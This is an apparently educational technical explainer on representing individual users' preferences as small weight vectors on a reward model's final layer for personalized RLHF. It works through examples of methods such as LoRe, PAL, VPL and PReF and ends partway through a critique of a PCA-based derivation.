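# Representing a user's preferences as a small vector of weights on a reward model's final layer

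## How a reward model scores a response, and where a user's preferences can enter

A reward model is a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, which should be higher the more people would prefer that response. Chatbot developers use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a stage of training in which a language model produces many responses and an algorithm adjusts the model to favour the kind that score well. They need reward models because people can recognise a good answer far more easily than they can write down what makes it good, as the survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) points out. Human raters compare a limited sample of responses, and the reward model extends their judgments to responses that nobody has rated.

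Most reward models give a response the same score for every user, even though users want different things, such as thoroughness or friendliness. Recent research proposes keeping nearly all of the reward model unchanged and giving each user a short list of numbers, called a user vector, that changes only the last step of the scoring.

### Features and the head

Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model. The language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and each layer computes a new list of numbers for every token from the previous layer's lists. The last hidden layer's list for the final token depends on the whole prompt and response. The d numbers in that list are the features, e(x,y), of response y to prompt x, and the network that produces them is the backbone. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with about 8 billion parameters, has d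 = 4096, and Google's smaller gemma-2B has d = 2048.

A language model would use these features to predict the next token. In a reward model, a single linear layer takes the place of that last step. This is the head, a vector v of d weights, and the reward is the product of the two lists:

r(x,y) = v · e(x,y) = v₁e₁ + v₂e₂ + … + v_d e_d

Suppose there were only two features, detail and warmth. Response A has detail 2 and warmth 0, and response B has detail 1 and warmth 2. With the common head (1, 0.3), A scores 1 × 2 + 0.3 × 0 = 2.0, and B scores 1 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 = 1.6. Real features aren't labeled this way, and a quality like warmth is typically spread over many of them, but the arithmetic is the same with 4096 terms.

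### From scores to choices

Raters rarely supply scores. They supply comparisons, each a judgment that one response to a prompt is better than another. The usual bridge between the two is the Bradley-Terry model, which makes the probability of a choice depend on the difference in reward alone:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

Equal scores give a probability of one half. In the example, A scores 0.4 higher than the other response, so the model predicts that a rater picks A with probability 0.60.

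Training looks for weights that make the recorded choices likely. For each comparison, with y⁺ the preferred response and y⁻ the rejected one, the loss is

log(1 + exp(−(r(x,y⁺) − r(x,y⁻))))

and the training procedure minimises its sum over all comparisons. If the rater picked A, the common head incurs a loss of 0.51 on this pair. If the rater picked B, the loss is 0.91, and training will shift the weights towards warmth.

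Freezing the backbone fixes the features, so training fits only the head v. Because the reward is linear in the features, the gap v · e(x,y⁺) − v · e(x,y⁻) equals v · Δ, where Δ = e(x,y⁺) − e(x,y⁻) is the difference vector. The loss becomes log(1 + exp(−v · Δ)), which depends on the two responses only through Δ. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, use this form to treat a set of preferences as a direction in feature space. A head ranks the preferred response higher when v · Δ is positive.

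Whatever the two responses share cancels out, so comparisons don't show how good the two are in absolute terms. Scaling up the head makes the predictions more confident but doesn't change any ranking. For example, doubling the head from (1, 0.3) to (2, 0.6) keeps A and B in the same order but raises the probability of choosing A to 0.69. In this scheme, representing a person whose tastes differ from the common ones only requires a head that points in a different direction.

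For a user whose weights are (0.5, 0.9), A scores 1.0 and B scores 2.3, so the model predicts a 0.79 probability that the user will choose B. The features of the two responses have not changed. A's features minus B's equal (1, −2), so a user who weights detail more than twice as heavily as warmth is more likely to choose A, and a user below that ratio is more likely to choose B.

Preferences could enter elsewhere, for instance through a description of the user in the prompt or by retraining the backbone. The advantage of using the head is that the backbone, which does nearly all of the computation, has to run only once per response. Scoring that response for one more person then takes d multiplications.

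### What one head does to people who disagree

Standard practice is to pool all raters' comparisons and fit one head to them. If one person picks A and another picks B, their losses sum to log(1 + exp(−z)) + log(1 + exp(z)), where z is A's reward minus B's. The sum is smallest at z = 0, which predicts a 50% chance that each person picks A, even though one preferred A and the other preferred B.

When users disagree about two answers, the one the majority prefers gets the higher reward. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives the example of a chatbot that advises high-school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather read about something other than the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. If these users make up 80 per cent of the total and everyone picks the answer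 more useful to them, the best-fitting reward for the answer about the grant is lower by ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4. The gap would be the same even if the poorer students' chance of affording college depended on that information, because the comparisons record only which answer each student prefers, not how much depends on it.

With more than two responses, the pooled Bradley-Terry fit ranks them by Borda count, an old voting rule. A response's Borda count is the average probability that a randomly drawn person prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved this result for data that omits the raters' identities, assuming unlimited comparisons and a separate, unconstrained score for every response. A head that is linear in fixed features will therefore only approximate the rule. The result holds because, at the minimum of the loss, each response's average predicted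 win rate must equal its average observed win rate, and a higher score always means a higher predicted win rate.

For example, suppose 51 people in 100 rank three responses F, P, J from best to worst, and the other 49 rank them P, J, F. F beats each of the others in a head-to-head vote, with 51 per cent both times. But P gets 49 per cent of the votes against F and all of them against J, an average of 74.5 per cent, so it gets a higher reward than F, which averages 51. Halpern and colleagues describe this as favouring breadth of acceptability over depth of support, and note the classic complaint that it rewards bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike.

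Training can turn small differences in reward into large differences in probability. In an idealised form of RLHF, the tuned model's probability for a response is proportional to its original probability times exp(βr), where r is the reward and β controls how strongly training favours high-reward responses. The reward gap of 0.4 between A and B multiplies the odds of A over B by about 1.5 when β is 1, and by about 55 when β is 10.

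Trained reward models do not reliably show small score gaps where people are divided, even though the coin-flip calculation suggests that a pooled model would. In experiments for *Diverging Preferences* (2024), reward models predicted similar score gaps on pairs that split the annotators and pairs where they agreed, even after training on every annotator's label. A developer therefore cannot rely on the size of the gap to find the prompts on which people differ.

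A single direction can predict preferences poorly when users disagree. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) simulated 60 users with different positive and negative weights on ten concepts and had all of them judge the same responses. Users disagreed about which response was better in 37 per cent of the distinct pairs. One direction fitted to all users ranked 52 per cent of the held-out comparisons (those not used in fitting) correctly, hardly better than guessing, while a separate direction fitted to each user ranked 91 per cent correctly. The simulated users were designed to disagree, so these results don't measure how much real people disagree.

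### Why not a full head for each person

A separate v for each user could represent that user's preferences, but it would be hard to fit from the user's own comparisons, because v has 4096 entries and each person will make only a limited number of comparisons.

Each comparison supplies one difference vector, and the gradient of the loss on that comparison is a multiple of it. Thirty comparisons can therefore move a head along at most 30 independent directions and leave it unchanged in the remaining 4,066. As long as the difference vectors are linearly independent, as they usually are when there are far fewer of them than features, some head fits every comparison perfectly, even if the person answered by tossing a coin. A perfect fit is therefore no evidence that the head has captured the person's preferences. A penalty on large weights will select one head among the many that fit, but in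 most of the 4,096 directions the result depends on the penalty rather than the person's answers.

Existing datasets contain far fewer comparisons per user than a full head would need, and a new chatbot user has supplied none. Eldagla and colleagues used two datasets that record who made each judgment. From Community Alignment, a study with 15,000 participants in five countries, they sampled 200 English-language users with at least 50 usable comparisons each; the median was 225. PRISM gathered feedback from 1,500 people across 75 countries, and its test portion has a median of 15 comparisons per person and a maximum of 32. They describe PRISM as having an order of magnitude less data per user than Community Alignment.

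### The origin in recommender systems

Shops and film services faced the same problem earlier. Each customer rates or compares only a tiny part of the catalogue, too little to reveal their tastes without data from other customers, but the goal is a separate ranking for everyone. Collaborative ranking handles this by assuming that tastes share a common structure. The scores that users would give to items form a table with one row per user and one column per item. If this table has low rank r, every row is a weighted sum of the same r preference vectors, so r weights fully describe a user.

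Lu and Negahban (2014), in *Individualized Rank Aggregation using Nuclear Norm Regularization*, combined this assumption with the Bradley-Terry model and bounded the error in recovering the whole table from pairwise choices. Park, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Preference Completion*, found that each user has to make r(1 + items/users) comparisons, ignoring constants and logarithms, where r is the table's rank. A user modelled alone would have to make r × items. With 1,000 users, 1,000 items and rank 4, that is 8 comparisons instead of 4,000. Constants and logarithms would raise both figures considerably, but the reason for the saving stays the same. Other users' comparisons are used to learn the shared structure, so a new user's comparisons only have to determine that user's position within it.

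A table with a column for each item does not work for chatbots, because there are too many possible replies to list. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, which is small for current models, there are about 10⁴⁵ possible ten-token replies, so nearly every reply is new and has no column in the table. A reward model's features avoid this problem because they assign a list of numbers to any text. The r shared preference vectors over items can then become a few shared functions of the features.

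Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), a different group from the 2015 one, developed a theory for this version of the idea in language models in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*. They assumed that a shared function compresses the d features into K numbers, with K far smaller than d, and that each person's reward is linear in those K numbers. When the shared function is also linear, person u has the head V w_u, where V is a d-by-K matrix common to everyone and w_u is the user vector. Their method fits the shared function and all the user vectors together by maximum likelihood. For a new person, it freezes the shared function and fits only the K weights.

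Fitting a separate full head for each of N users requires N × d parameters, while the shared form requires d × K + N × K. With 1,000 users, 4096 features and K = 8, that is about 4.1 million parameters against 41,000. The paper's error bound also has a shared part and a personal part. The error from the shared function shrinks as comparisons from all users accumulate, while the error from a person's own vector depends on K and on how many comparisons that person has made. The guarantee requires that users' vectors spread over all K dimensions, and that the central assumption is true, namely that real people's rewards have this form.

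The paper's experiment offers little evidence on that last point. It used comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts and kept the five most prolific raters, with 5,373 training comparisons each. That is more than the 4096 features of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, so the experiment did not test the scarcity of data that motivates the theory. Training only the final layer, with the whole language model frozen, also did worse than retraining the upper 30 per cent of the layers, and Park and colleagues concluded that personalization needed the more general form.

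Later work nevertheless returned to the frozen backbone. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025) credit collaborative ranking as the source of the low-rank reward modeling in *LoRe*, which fits a new user's weights from a handful of comparisons. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) starts from the same product of a user's weights and a few shared reward functions.

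## Ways to attach a user vector to the final layer

The four main ways to turn the common head v into a personal one are to multiply its entries by personal factors, replace it, build each head from a few shared directions, or add a personal deviation to a population head. These forms differ in how many numbers they store for each user and in which heads those numbers can produce. If a form cannot produce a user's true head, more comparisons from that user will not fix that.

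### Rescaling the common head

Rescaling gives user u a factor s_j for every feature and multiplies the head element by element, an operation with the symbol ⊙:

r_u(x,y) = (s_u ⊙ v) · e(x,y) = s₁v₁e₁ + s₂v₂e₂ + … + s_d v_d e_d

In the two-feature example, the common head is (1, 0.3), the weights for detail and warmth. Multiplying these weights by the factors (0.5, 3) gives (0.5, 0.9), the head of the user who preferred the warmer response B. Setting every factor to 1 leaves the common head unchanged, which is a sensible starting point for a new user.

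Rescaling is a special case of replacing the head, because a rescaled head is also a list of d weights. Rescaling can match any target head t by setting s_j = t_j / v_j, except on features where v_j = 0. If the common head were (1, 0), no factor could give warmth a nonzero weight, and every user with a positive factor on detail would choose A.

Exact zeros are rare in a trained head with 4096 entries, but small weights cause a milder form of the same problem. Raising a weight from 0.001 to 0.5 requires a factor of 500, which is hard to learn under a penalty that keeps factors near 1. Pooled training gives small weights to features on which raters are evenly split, so rescaling works poorly for the features that most need a personal weight.

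Developers can keep the factors positive, for example by storing their logarithms. A positive factor can strengthen or weaken a weight but never change its sign, so it can't turn a liking for a feature into a dislike. A user who finds warmth cloying might need a warmth weight of −0.3, which would require a factor of −1. Positive factors can still change a user's choice when it involves a trade-off, as between A, which has more detail, and B, which has more warmth. But a third response with detail 3 and warmth 1 has more of both features than A, so every user with positive factors prefers it to A, including the one who wanted a short, businesslike reply.

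The restriction applies to single features, but the qualities people have names for usually spread over many features, so positive factors can still turn a liking for such a quality into a dislike. Suppose that making a reply more formal raises detail by 1 and lowers warmth by 1. Under the common head (1, 0.3), this adds 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 to the reward. With factors (0.2, 1), the head becomes (0.2, 0.3), and the same edit changes the reward by 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1.

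Rescaling in this form saves no storage, since each user needs d factors. A developer could divide the features into K groups and give each group one factor, so that each user needs only K numbers. The head is then a weighted sum of K fixed pieces of v, one per group.

### Building heads from shared directions

Full replacement stores a separate v_u of d numbers and can reach every head, but a user's comparisons rarely suffice to fit it. The low-rank form, V w_u, keeps the user's share to K numbers without tying the pieces to v. This is the form in LoRe, which Bose and colleagues describe from the other end, as a mixture of K scores. Each column of V is a complete head of its own, so multiplying it by the features gives a score, and the user vector mixes the scores:

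r_u(x,y) = w₁(V₁ · e) + w₂(V₂ · e) + … + w_K(V_K · e)

The two descriptions are algebraically the same, but the mixture takes less computation. Once a server has the K scores for a response, scoring it for each additional user takes K multiplications instead of d.

If the weights can take any sign, a user's head can be any weighted sum of V's columns. With the single column (1, 0.3), the only possible heads are multiples of the common head, so the user with head (0.5, 0.9) can't be represented. Adding the column (0, 1) makes every head possible, because the example has only two features. With 4096 features and K = 8, the possible heads form an eight-dimensional subspace of a 4096-dimensional space, so this form depends on training V so that the subspace captures how people differ.

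Bose and colleagues also allow the K scores to come from a small neural network on top of the frozen features, or from a backbone whose earlier layers are trained further. In both variants, all users share the altered features, and each user still has only K weights. Their experiments used the linear version.

### Separating what people share from what they don't

Reward Basis Decomposition (RBD), the method of Eldagla and colleagues, splits the user vector in two:

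r_u(x,y) = e(x,y) · V(w̄ + δ_u)

Here w̄ is shared by the whole population, δ_u is the user's deviation from it, and V w̄ is the population direction. If V has columns (1, 0) and (0, 1) and w̄ = (1, 0.3), then a user with δ_u = (−0.5, 0.6) has the head (0.5, 0.9) used earlier.

The split doesn't expand the set of possible heads, because w̄ + δ_u is another list of K signed numbers, but it changes the effect of the penalties. Training penalises the squared length of V w̄ with strength λ_pop and the average squared length of V δ_u with strength λ_δ. In a plain low-rank model with a penalty on the length of each head, a user with very little data ends up near a head of all zeros, which predicts a 50% probability for every pair, while in RBD the same user ends up near the population direction. Setting every δ_u to zero also leaves a working reward model for the whole population, and comparing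 it with the full model measures how much the personal terms contribute.

The data alone cannot separate the population part from the personal part, because adding a vector to w̄ and subtracting it from every δ_u changes no prediction. The penalties therefore determine the split. At the best fit, the average of the personal terms V δ_u equals λ_pop/λ_δ times the population direction. Eldagla and colleagues used λ_pop = 0.01 and λ_δ = 10 in their analysis of that direction, a ratio of 0.001, so their population term is almost exactly the average user's head.

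| Form | Head of user u | Numbers per user | Heads it can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescaling | s_u ⊙ v | d | Any head that is zero wherever v is zero; with positive factors, only those whose signs also match v |
| Replacement | v_u | d | All heads |
| Low-rank | V w_u | K | Weighted sums of V's columns; with simplex weights, only averages of them |
| Population plus deviation | V(w̄ + δ_u) | K | The same as low-rank with signed weights |

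### Simplex weights and signed weights

LoRe constrains the user vector to a simplex, meaning that its entries must be non-negative and sum to one. The program stores K unrestricted numbers for each user, exponentiates them, and divides each result by the sum of the results. Because the weights must sum to one, only K − 1 of them are free. Each user is therefore a blend of K types, and each user's head is a weighted average of V's columns.

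One argument for the simplex constraint is that it limits the scale of each user's rewards. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* that comparisons carry little information about how large a person's rewards should be. The fitted scale can vary widely between users, which disrupts training a single language model on everyone's rewards. If signed weights fit all of a user's few comparisons perfectly, training can keep lowering the loss by making the weights larger, unless a penalty stops it. Under the simplex constraint, a user's reward gap between two responses is a weighted average of the K columns' gaps, so it can't exceed the largest of them.

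Simplex weights cannot represent a user who dislikes what a column rewards unless another column penalises it. With K = 1, the only permitted weight is 1, so all users have the same head. A signed weight on that column lets some users reward what others penalise. Eldagla and colleagues found that, on their simulated users with planted disagreements, one column with simplex weights ranked 51 per cent of held-out comparisons correctly, while one column with signed weights ranked 89 per cent correctly. With a second column, simplex weights also reached 89 per cent.

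A short derivation explains the match. A signed weight c on a direction v gives the head cv. Non-negative weights a and b on v and its opposite, −v, give

a v + b(−v) = (a − b) v

The difference a − b can equal any real number c. If c ≥ 0, then a = c and b = 0 work, and if c < 0, then a = 0 and b = −c work. Both schemes can therefore produce exactly the multiples of v.

LoRe's weights must also sum to one, so b = 1 − a and the head is (2a − 1)v, which limits the multiplier to between −1 and 1. This limit does little harm because only the multiplier's sign affects which response ranks higher, and training can lengthen v if more confident predictions would fit users' choices better.

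Non-negative weights need only one extra column to match signed weights, not twice as many. Given two directions v₁ and v₂, add a third column equal to −(v₁ + v₂). Non-negative weights a, b and c then produce (a − c)v₁ + (b − c)v₂, and a large enough c makes either coefficient negative. The same works for any K, so K + 1 simplex-weighted columns can rank responses in every way that K signed columns can. The choice between signed and simplex weights matters most when K is very small, and only if people hold opposite tastes along a shared direction. When Eldagla and colleagues fitted one signed direction to real users, the weight was negative in 13 of 1,000 fits.

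### Why a single coordinate has no fixed meaning

It is tempting to read a user vector as a profile, with the third number standing for, say, how much the person likes humour. With signed weights this doesn't work. Take any invertible K-by-K matrix R, replace V by VR, and replace every user vector w by R⁻¹w. Then

(VR)(R⁻¹w) = V w

so every user keeps the same head and every prediction stays the same. No amount of preference data can show which version is right, a situation that statisticians call a lack of identifiability.

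A coordinate of the user vector can have the opposite sign from the user's preference, as the two-feature example shows. With columns (1, 0) and (0, 1), the user with head (0.5, 0.9) has the user vector (0.5, 0.9). Changing the second column to (1, 1) changes the vector for the same head to (−0.4, 0.9), since −0.4 × (1, 0) + 0.9 × (1, 1) = (0.5, 0.9). The first coordinate is now negative, even though the first column still stands for detail alone and the user still likes detail.

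Distances between user vectors change as well. The distance between this user's vector and that of someone with the common head (1, 0.3) grows from about 0.78 to 1.25 under the new columns. Grouping people by their raw vectors can therefore produce clusters that depend on which columns training happened to produce. Requiring V's columns to be perpendicular and of length one makes the distances between user vectors equal the distances between heads. The columns can still be rotated, however, so single coordinates remain arbitrary.

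A user's full head V w_u, the population direction V w̄ and the set of heads that V can produce are the same for every choice of R, so a researcher can compare them with other directions in feature space. Eldagla and colleagues report only such quantities, because a suitable R can give a column of V any cosine similarity to a concept such as confidence. For the same reason, they apply their penalties to V w̄ and V δ_u. Penalizing only the user's K numbers would achieve little in joint training, since V could double while the numbers halved. When they need separate axes, they compute the directions along which users' heads vary most and rotate these with varimax, a standard procedure that makes each axis depend strongly on a few entries and weakly on the rest.

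The simplex constraint rules out most choices of R, but not always all of them. Suppose V has the columns (1, 0) and (0, 1), and all users put between 0.2 and 0.8 of their weight on the first. If the columns move inwards to (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), every user is still between them, and a user whose weight on the first column was 0.8 now has a weight of 0.875. The columns are determined only when some users have weights at the extremes, and even then the order of the columns is arbitrary.

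A product can still store user vectors. Once V is frozen, vectors fitted to it are comparable with each other. If a developer retrains V, the stored vectors lose their meaning and have to be refitted or converted.

### Distances, latent codes and changes to earlier layers

Some methods give each user a compact representation without making the reward a weighted sum of fixed features.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PAL*, a method that first appeared as a preprint in 2024, give each user an ideal point: an imaginary response that would suit that person best. A real response scores well if it lies close to this point. In their first model, PAL-A,

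r_u(x,y) = −‖f(e(x,y)) − f(a_u)‖², where a_u = w₁p₁ + … + w_K p_K

The p's are K prototype points that all users share, w is a user vector on the simplex, and f is a learned map. In the versions that need less compute, f is a two-layer network on a frozen model. Chen and colleagues omit the minus sign and treat smaller values as better. Representing a new user again takes only K numbers.

Scoring responses by their distance from a user's ideal point can capture a preference for a moderate amount of a feature. Suppose f leaves the features unchanged and a user's ideal is detail 1.2 and warmth 1.5. Response B, with detail 1 and warmth 2, has a squared distance of 0.29, while A has 2.89, so the user picks B. A gushing reply with detail 1 and warmth 5 has a squared distance of 12.29 and ranks last. Under the linear head with weights (0.5, 0.9), it would rank first with a score of 5.0.

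PAL-A is closer to the linear scheme than it looks, however. Expanding the square gives

−‖f(e)‖² + 2 f(a_u) · f(e) − ‖f(a_u)‖²

The last term is the same for every response, so it cancels when two responses are compared. The middle term is a weighted sum of the mapped features, with the head 2f(a_u) as the weights. Only the first term is nonlinear in the mapped features, and it is the same for all users. Users therefore still differ only through a linear head, while a shared penalty on extreme responses produces the effect of "enough". Because the head is computed by passing the user vector through f, mixing two users' vectors does not necessarily give the same mix of their heads.

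PAL-B, the second model, uses an inner product instead of distance. Each prototype is a function of the prompt, so the same user vector can favour detail for a physics question and brevity for a greeting. Bose and colleagues observe that this is a special case of their general form, with K shared scores and K weights per user.

Chen and colleagues tested PAL-B on summaries of Reddit posts, with labels based on length so that a majority of users preferred the longer summary and a minority the shorter. With two prototypes and ten comparisons from each new user, the larger version of PAL-B ranked 92 per cent of new users' pairs correctly. A method that fine-tuned a language model with individual user embeddings scored 91 per cent on the users it had trained on but only 55 per cent on new users. The result shows that simplex weights can sort people from a few comparisons when they form two groups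 with opposite preferences. It is much weaker evidence about real raters, because their preferences did not supply the labels.

Variational preference learning (VPL), the method of Poddar and colleagues, infers the user vector instead of fitting it. An encoder network takes a few of the user's comparisons and outputs a probability distribution over a latent code z, a list of numbers that represents the user's unobserved characteristics. A second network takes the response and the code and returns the reward r(x,y,z). Training optimises both networks to predict the user's choices and penalises differences between the encoder's distribution and a fixed prior over codes.

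In VPL, the code z need not act as a set of weights. Changing z can raise the reward of one response and lower that of another in ways that no single change to the head could reproduce, and doubling z doesn't generally double the reward. This makes VPL more flexible, but there is no head V w_u to inspect. Adapting to a new user takes one pass through the encoder and no fitting, so the result depends on how well the encoder learned to infer preferences from other users' comparisons.

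By the formulas Bose and colleagues give for their experiments, VPL trains about 2.4 million parameters regardless of the number of users. With K = 8 and 1,000 users, PAL also trains about 2.4 million, while LoRe trains about 41,000. LoRe adds eight parameters for each additional user, so it would exceed VPL's total at roughly 290,000 users.

Poddar and colleagues reported gains of 10 to 25 per cent over earlier methods in predicting preferences, on language data they had set up so that users disagreed. Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) found weaker results in an independent test. In *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, they ran both VPL and PAL on real users of PRISM and of Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors choose between two anonymous chatbots. Accuracy ranged from 54 to 61 per cent, compared with 50 for guessing. The benchmark was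 deliberately hard, as it keeps only pairs on which several language-model judges disagreed.

All the methods so far can work from frozen features, and no head can recover a distinction that those features fail to carry. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF*, therefore personalise the layers underneath. They build on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves a large weight matrix Θ frozen and adds to it the product of two thin matrices. Their version gives user u the matrix

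Θ + B W_u

where all users share B and each has a W_u. If Θ were the head itself, a single column of d weights, then W_u would be a list of k numbers and the result would be v + B W_u, which is a common head plus a low-rank deviation. Applied to earlier layers, the same formula changes the features themselves, and in a way that differs from user to user.

The personal part is then no longer small. Liu and colleagues used k = 32 on two matrices in every layer, which comes to about 8.4 million numbers per user for the 32-layer Llama-3 8B. In their theory, the number of comparisons needed from each user grows with k times the width of the matrix, whereas for linear heads it grows with k alone.

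The method was tested on the same five prolific Reddit raters as Park and colleagues used. It ranked 74.65 per cent of test comparisons correctly on Llama-3 8B, against 73.25 for the best earlier method, and 66.93 against 66.13 on the older GPT-J 6B. With 6,190 test comparisons, chance alone moves each figure by about 0.6 points, so the gain on GPT-J is hard to tell from noise. The best versions started by training one adapter on everyone's data. Such a method also loses the main computational advantage of working at the final layer, because the backbone has to run again for every user.

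## How the shared directions are learned

Four procedures from 2025 for learning the shared directions V differ mainly in the data they need. LoRe fits V to comparisons labeled with who made them, and PReF also needs several people to judge the same pairs. Decomposed Reward Models (DRM) use no information about users. The Reward Feature Model (RFM) retrains the backbone along with V.

### Fitting the directions and the users together

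LoRe starts from comparisons grouped by user. A frozen reward model turns each one into a difference vector Δ, and VᵀΔ is then a list of K score gaps, one for each column of V. Bose and colleagues choose V and all the user vectors together to minimise

Σ_u (1/n_u) Σ_i log(1 + exp(−w_u · VᵀΔ_ui))

where n_u is the number of comparisons from user u, Δ_ui is the difference vector of the i-th one, and every w_u lies on the simplex. This is the usual Bradley-Terry loss with V w_u in place of the common head. Dividing by n_u gives all users the same total influence, however many comparisons each has made.

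Gradient descent adjusts the columns of V and the users' weights at the same time. When the model gives a low probability to a user's choice, the update moves every column of V towards that comparison's difference vector, in proportion to the user's weight on the column. For a user with weights 0.6 and 0.4, the first column moves 1.5 times as far as the second. The same update shifts the user's weight towards whichever column scores the chosen response higher relative to the rejected one. Over many updates, users with similar tastes come to put weight on the same columns, although nobody has specified what the columns should stand for.

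All three versions of LoRe's shared part are trained with the same loss, but they need different amounts of compute. With the linear map V or a small neural network, a developer can compute the frozen features once and reuse them. Adapting the earlier layers requires running the backbone at every training step. For the linear map, Bose and colleagues use Adam, a standard variant of gradient descent, and choose K from values between 2 and 50 by checking accuracy on held-out comparisons. Training produces V and a vector for every user in the data.

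The main weakness is that the data may not determine V. In the PRISM experiment, 643 users contributed an average of 3.84 training comparisons each, or about 2,500 in total. That is fewer than the 4096 weights in a single column of V, so one head could probably fit all of them perfectly, just as a full head can fit one person's few comparisons. The loss has no penalty on V to favor one perfect fit over another, so the learned V depends on where training starts and when it stops. Even so, Bose and colleagues report better held-out accuracy on PRISM than a pooled head achieves.

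### Why the joint fit is hard, and a better place to start

The loss is convex in either V or the user vectors when the other is fixed, so gradient descent on one at a time can't get stuck in a poor local minimum. The loss isn't convex in both together, because the reward multiplies them.

The smallest case has one feature, one column v and one signed user weight w. For a comparison with Δ = 1, the loss is log(1 + exp(−wv)). It is 0.018 at both w = v = 2 and w = v = −2, because wv = 4 in both cases. Halfway between them, at w = v = 0, the loss is 0.693. The loss is therefore not convex in w and v together, because a convex function can't be higher at the midpoint than at both ends. Training can also stall at zero, because the gradient for v is proportional to w and the gradient for w is proportional to v.

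The simplex constraint rules out this example but doesn't remove the problem. In any good solution with two columns, swapping the columns and every user's two weights leaves the predictions unchanged. At the midpoint between the original and swapped solutions, both columns are equal and every user has the weights (0.5, 0.5), so everyone gets the same head. If personalization lowered the loss at all, this midpoint is worse than both solutions. If training starts there, the two columns receive identical updates, so they stay equal and all users continue to share one head.

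Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, report that joint training from a random start gave unstable results and sometimes uninformative user vectors. Their method, PReF, finds a starting point by a different route. It arranges the data in a table with one row per user and one column per pair of responses, and enters 1 if the user chose the first response and 0 if the user chose the second. Training then has four steps:

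1. Compute a singular value decomposition (SVD) of the table and keep the K largest components. Each component is a pattern formed by multiplying one number per user by one number per pair.
2. Take the K numbers for each user as that user's starting vector, and the K numbers for each pair as its starting score gaps. The singular values, which measure the size of each component, are split evenly between the two by taking square roots.
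3. Train a network to predict these score gaps from the text of the prompt and responses, by least squares. The SVD only covers pairs in the table, whereas the network can score new ones.
4. Train the network and the user vectors together on the Bradley-Terry likelihood, with a penalty on the squared length of the user vectors.

The first step helps because it can separate users with different preferences before any model processes the text of the replies. Suppose four people judge three pairs, each with a detailed reply first and a warm one second. Two people always choose the detailed reply and the other two always choose the warm one. After subtracting one half from every entry in the table of choices, the first two rows are (½, ½, ½) and the other two are (−½, −½, −½). A single component reproduces the whole table, with (1, 1, −1, −1) for the users, which separates the two groups, and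 (½, ½, ½) for the pairs.

This starting point is only approximate, because the low-rank assumption applies to rewards, while the table contains choices. For small reward gaps z, the probability σ(z) is about ½ + z/4, so subtracting one half from the table of probabilities gives roughly a quarter of the table of reward gaps. The paper's algorithm decomposes the 0s and 1s without subtracting one half, so one component mostly reproduces that constant. The fourth step can correct such errors because it fits the likelihood directly.

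Shenfeld and colleagues found that either the user vectors or the network's outputs tended to become very large, which hurt performance. The penalty is meant to prevent this. In principle, penalizing only the user vectors isn't enough, because the outputs can grow to compensate. The penalty probably works in practice because the SVD initialization gives the vectors and outputs similar scales and training lasts only 500 to 1,000 steps.

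Shenfeld and colleagues tested both additions by training each version of the method with ten random seeds. Replacing the SVD start with random vectors made results vary much more from seed to seed, particularly for new users. Removing the penalty also increased the variation. This is good evidence that the SVD start makes training more reliable, but the tests used their own network and largely simulated choices, so they don't show how much LoRe's simpler linear fit would gain from it.

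PReF's main limitation is its need for overlapping judgments. If no two people judge the same pair, no two rows of the table have an entry in the same column. When blank entries count as zero, each SVD component then reproduces one user's row, and with choices coded as ½ and −½, the K largest components correspond to the K users with the most judgments. PRISM has this problem because its participants wrote their own prompts. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o simulate PRISM participants from their profiles, with 50 simulated users judging each pair. This produced about 110,000 choices and filled around 3 per cent of the table.

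Their other dataset, Attributes, has 84 simulated users who all judged the same 100 pairs. Each user was assigned two traits, such as a liking for concise or formal replies, so the learned directions can be compared with known traits. Shenfeld and colleagues computed the main axes of variation in the network's outputs and asked GPT-4 to describe the responses at both ends of each axis. The descriptions included "Informal vs. Formal" and "Conciseness vs. Elaborateness", which are close to two of the seven traits used in the dataset. On the PRISM data with simulated choices, accuracy improved with more training data and with larger networks, and the difference in accuracy between larger and smaller networks shrank as the data grew.

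### Directions without user labels

DRM avoids the joint fit. Luo and colleagues took about 550,000 comparisons, some labelled by people and others by GPT-4, and ran a frozen model on both responses in each. They then applied principal component analysis (PCA) to the difference vectors. PCA finds perpendicular directions and orders them from most to least variance in the data. Each of these components has d entries and can serve as a head, and the chosen components together form V.

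The procedure uses no user labels or gradient descent, and every run gives the same components apart from their signs. Because the signs are arbitrary, Luo and colleagues also include the negative of each component. Their experiments on adapting to a new preference use 50 components and the 50 negatives.

Luo and colleagues motivate PCA with a derivation. They subtract the mean from the difference vectors, leaving centred vectors z with covariance matrix C, and look for the head v that maximises

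average of log σ(v · z) − λ‖v‖²

The gradient is the average of (1 − σ(v · z)) z, minus 2λv. For small values of t, they write 1 − σ(t) ≈ ½ + ct with an unspecified constant c. The ½ drops out because z averages to zero, and setting the remaining gradient to zero gives

C v = (2λ/c) v

This is the equation for an eigenvector of C, and the eigenvectors of C are the principal components. Luo and colleagues conclude that there is an approximate relationship between preference learning and PCA.

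The sign of c undermines this argument. Since 1 − σ(t) falls as t rises, c is −1/4, and the equation becomes C v = −8λ v. A covariance matrix has no negative eigenvalues, so the only solution is v = 0.

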